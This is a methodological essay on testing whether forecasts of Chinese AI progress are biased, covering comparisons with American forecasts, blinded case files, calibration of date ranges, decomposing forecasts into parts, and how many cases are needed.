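Forecasters may underestimate Chinese AI progress simply because they underestimate all AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. Subject expertise doesn't seem to help much. In a 2022 contest with 169 participants, experts and superforecasters did about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, some of which weren't about AI, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

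The control is to ask the same people about both countries on the same day, and subtract:

national error = signed error for China − signed error for the United States

Suppose a forecaster expects an American model to reach some level in January 2028 and a Chinese model to reach it in September 2028. The American model gets there in July 2027 and the Chinese one in January 2028, so the forecasts were six and eight months too late. The error specific to China is the two-month difference, because the forecaster also underestimated American progress by six months. Checking only the Chinese forecast would overstate the bias as eight months.

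That is also the error in the forecast lag, since the forecaster expected China to trail by eight months and it trailed by six. Researchers can therefore run the control by asking directly how long China will take to match an American model that doesn't exist yet, without anyone having to guess when that model will arrive.

Subtraction can suggest a bias about China when the forecaster overestimates every wait by the same proportion. Suppose this forecaster made both predictions in January 2026. The American model took 18 months instead of the predicted 24, and the Chinese one took 24 instead of 32. Both predictions were a third too long, but the error was 6 months for the American model and 8 for the Chinese one, which gives the same +2. The ratio of predicted to actual wait helps identify such cases because it accounts for the length of the wait. If the subtraction shows a national error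 and the ratio doesn't, the evidence for a bias about China is weak.

The comparison should also involve similar tasks. Forecasting when a leader will reach a new level is different from forecasting when a follower will match it, so a difference in forecast errors might have nothing to do with nationality. American companies also follow each other, which allows a comparison between American and Chinese followers. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4 came within a point of OpenAI's o3 after 84 days, while the first Chinese model to do so took 204. If forecasters had expected 120 days for a second American company and 300 for a Chinese one, their forecasts would have been too long by similar proportions, 43% and 47%.

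General underestimation varies with what is being forecast and when, so a correction measured once can't be applied to every forecast. In December 2024, a forecaster writing on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, registered predictions for the end of 2025 that turned out somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on AI companies' revenue. A correction based on the revenue forecasts would have made the benchmark forecasts worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the institute's panel raised its expectations of AI's impact in the nine months or so before its survey of April and May 2026. Comparing a 2025 forecast for China with a 2026 forecast for the United States would make that change look like bias.

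The panel is probably the best existing source of data for this test. Its members answer questions every month, and one recent set concerned security and geopolitics, so they may already have made forecasts that researchers could pair. The institute's finding about the three benchmarks can't serve as data for this test because it concerns AI progress in general and doesn't separate the two countries.

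### The same file with and without the country's name

The domestic control can show that forecasts for two countries differ, but the difference may reflect real gaps in chips, money and much else. To isolate the effect of the country's name, researchers can give every forecaster the same file about a laboratory and tell only some of them which country it is in.

Researchers could build a file from the records behind the backtest. It might describe a laboratory that released a model in January 2025 with a score of 139.7, trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a month after the leading company had reached 142.7. Participants would forecast when the laboratory will get within a point of the leader's score. The laboratory was DeepSeek, and it took just over four months. Researchers would randomly assign participants to a version of the file that names no country, one that names China,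 or perhaps one that names South Korea, which would help show whether any effect is specific to China or applies to foreign countries in general.

Friedman's survey of officials, in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, is a good model. It placed randomised experiments inside an ordinary questionnaire, and more than 90% of the students in most classes took part because the colleges included it in their courses. The survey also found that officials made similar mistakes about present facts and about the future. This suggests that forecasts made from files on past cases, which researchers can score immediately, would reveal much the same bias as live forecasts.

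The number of people needed depends on how much their answers vary. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of *s* months and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *D* months, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 15.7 × (*s* / *D*)²

With *s* = 8 and *D* = 3, the test needs 112 people per group. Friedman's study had 1,894 participants, who could have been split into two groups to detect a difference of about one month.

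Suppose the group that sees no country predicts nine months and the group that sees "China" predicts 13. The four months added by the name are a bias only if they make the forecasts worse. If the laboratory took 12 months, the group that knew the country did better, and its members may have remembered export controls that the file left out. Each file therefore has to include the known handicaps, or the forecasts have to be scored against outcomes over many files, as in the other tests.

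Blinding can also fail. People who follow AI will recognise DeepSeek from its scores, and a file that mentions restricted chips reveals the country. Researchers should ask all participants at the end which country they had in mind, and separately analyse the answers of those who guessed correctly. Older cases are no easier to disguise. A file about an unnamed country with a small reactor and 30 tons of distilled calcium a month would be a good test of how much American analysts' judgement in 1947 depended on the word "Soviet", but many of the people qualified to answer would recognise the case.

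The result would also describe quick individual judgements. An agency's estimate passes through colleagues and managers, who might remove a prejudice or share it.

### Which side the misses fall on

Forecasters often give a range instead of a single date, such as an 80% chance that China will reach a given level between March and December 2027, with a 10% chance on each side. Across many well-calibrated forecasts like this, about 80% of outcomes should fall within the range, and the rest should fall before it about as often as after it.

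Out of 20 well-calibrated 80% ranges, four should miss, two on each side. If eight miss and four fall on each side, the forecaster is overconfident but not biased toward early or late dates. If eight miss and the capability arrives before the range begins in seven of them, the ranges are both too narrow and too late. If early and late misses were equally likely, seven or more of the eight would be early only 3.5% of the time.

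Past waits can show how wide a forecast's range should be. When Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, eight waits had ended, the shortest after 91 days and the longest after 451. If the ninth wait is equally likely to take any place in the order from shortest to longest, it has a seven in nine chance, or 78%, of falling between those two. So a forecaster who knew only the past waits should have given a range from February 2026 to February 2027. A narrower range may be justified, since the GPT-4 wait came from a period when Chinese companies had barely started, but the forecaster should be able to explain what extra knowledge supports it.

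*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* summarises several studies that tested the calibration of stated probabilities, but not of date ranges. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner scored 99 forecasts by American intelligence analysts and found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting contest for volunteers, events that people considered 95% likely happened about 85% of the time. These results don't show whether forecasts about foreign technology are biased, because the questions covered politics of every kind.

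A common mistake is to treat disagreement between forecasters as a predicted range for the outcome. In Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?*, 37 forecasters gave a probability of 81%, with 65% to 90% shown beside it, and the question resolved as yes. The 65% to 90% describes how much the forecasters differed, so one can't check whether the outcome fell inside it. That resolution also depends on a broad meaning of "frontier", since Epoch AI says every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

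An individual expert's range leaves out the disagreement between experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts. If both kinds of variation follow a normal curve and the panel as a whole is well calibrated, an 80% range as wide as one expert's, centred on the panel's average, would contain the outcome only about 64% of the time. If a report publishes the typical expert's range as the panel's, the panel will therefore look overconfident even when it isn't. The extra misses would fall on both sides, though, so the balance between early and late outcomes is still evidence about bias.

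A tester has to report the width of the forecast ranges as well as their coverage, because anyone can achieve perfect coverage with ranges of 50 years. The domestic control is necessary here too, because if AI suddenly accelerated, most outcomes would come earlier than their forecast ranges in every country at once.

### Writing down the parts

The tests so far detect a lean without finding its cause. That takes a record, made at the time of the forecast, with a separate entry for each part of it:

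- the milestone the foreign country has reached, and when
- the time the United States took, or will take, from there to the next milestone
- the pace factor before any national discount
- the discount, with the reason for it

Suppose an analyst believes that a Chinese laboratory reached a certain level in January 2027. The leading American laboratories took ten months to complete the next stage. The analyst thinks a follower would normally need 0.9 times as long, then adds 0.4 for the chip shortage, which makes 1.3 times as long, or 13 months. The analyst therefore forecasts that the laboratory will finish the stage in February 2028. In fact, it had reached the first level in November 2026 and finished the next stage 11 months later, in October 2027.

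The forecast was four months too late. Two months came from the starting point, and two from using a pace factor of 1.3 when the true one was 1.1. Some discount was correct, but it should have been 0.2 instead of 0.4. Without the discount, the analyst would have predicted the right month, October 2027, but only because a late starting point and an optimistic pace cancelled out. A critic who saw only that match might wrongly conclude that the discount was pure prejudice.

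The American interval needs its own entry because it is often also a forecast. If this analyst had expected the Americans to take 12 months instead of ten, the forecast Chinese date would have been another 2.6 months later (1.3 × 2), and that additional error would have been entirely about American AI.

The reason for each discount matters because some discounts, such as one for a steady chip shortage, count the same thing twice. After a few dozen forecasts, one could calculate how often discounts made for each reason brought the estimate closer to the truth. The results might show, for example, that a discount is justified for chips but not for censorship.

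We can separate the errors in the American estimate of June 1947 only because the analysts wrote down a starting point and an interval. But some forecasters will choose a date first and then invent a pace factor that produces it, so the record will show how they justified the forecast rather than how they reached it. Asking for the parts of the forecast before the date and having a program do the arithmetic helps, though this may change the forecasts being studied. The true starting date can also change when an index is recalculated, so the record should name which edition of the index it used.

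### How many cases are enough

Suppose ten forecasts about Chinese AI miss and eight of them are underestimates. If each miss were equally likely to go either way, eight or more would be underestimates about 5% of the time (56 of 1,024 equally likely sequences). Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles the chance to about 11%, which is the fairer figure for anyone who didn't predict the direction beforehand.

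Even this assumes the ten cases are independent, and AI milestones aren't. In the data behind the backtest, nine Chinese models between them matched all 12 American levels from GPT-4 to GPT-5.3 Codex. Qwen2.5 matched three of them on the same day, so if it had come out two months later, three errors would have changed together.

A change in the technology can also make many forecasts wrong at once. Before reasoning models appeared, the best scores rose by six points a year, and since then they have risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. A forecaster who did not foresee that change would have been wrong about many milestones, and a tester who counted each error separately would be counting one surprise several times.

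A rough correction is

effective number of cases = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

where *r* is the average correlation between the errors. With ten cases and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 2.7. Three coins all land heads one time in eight, so no pattern in those ten cases could be convincing by itself.

Weak biases take far more data to detect. If the true share of underestimates among misses were 70%, a tester would need about 37 independent misses for an 80% chance of detecting the bias. More scores for the same Chinese models would add few independent misses. Forecasts for other countries and technologies would add more, although a bias in forecasts of French missiles might not apply to Chinese AI.

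### Early results and cautious dates

Checking forecasts before their target year can reveal only underestimates, because a forecast can't prove too early until that year is over. Suppose analysts forecast that 20 capabilities will arrive in 2030, and ten will actually arrive before that year and ten after. Someone who checks at the end of 2028 finds that four have arrived, all of them underestimated. The ten overestimates won't count as errors for at least two more years, and by then people may have forgotten the forecasts.

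When a company releases a model, it reveals capabilities that forecasters missed, but analysts who wrongly believe in a secret Chinese model can keep believing that China is hiding it. To treat both errors fairly, a tester should list all the forecasts in advance, set a date for scoring them, and count a capability that hasn't appeared by its predicted date as an overestimate of at least the time elapsed since that date.

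The result also depends on whether a forecast date is a best guess or a deliberately early one. Suppose a cautious analyst names a date by which China has only a 20% chance of reaching a capability. If the analyst's uncertainty follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of ten months, that date is 8.4 months before the most likely one. Scoring it as a best guess would make the analyst seem to overestimate China by 8.4 months on average, even if the analyst's probabilities were accurate.

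If analysts give each capability a 20% chance of arriving by a certain date, we can score their forecasts by counting how many arrive by then. Out of 20, about four should. If ten do, the analysts have underestimated the country. A reader who took the dates for best guesses would expect about ten and find no bias.
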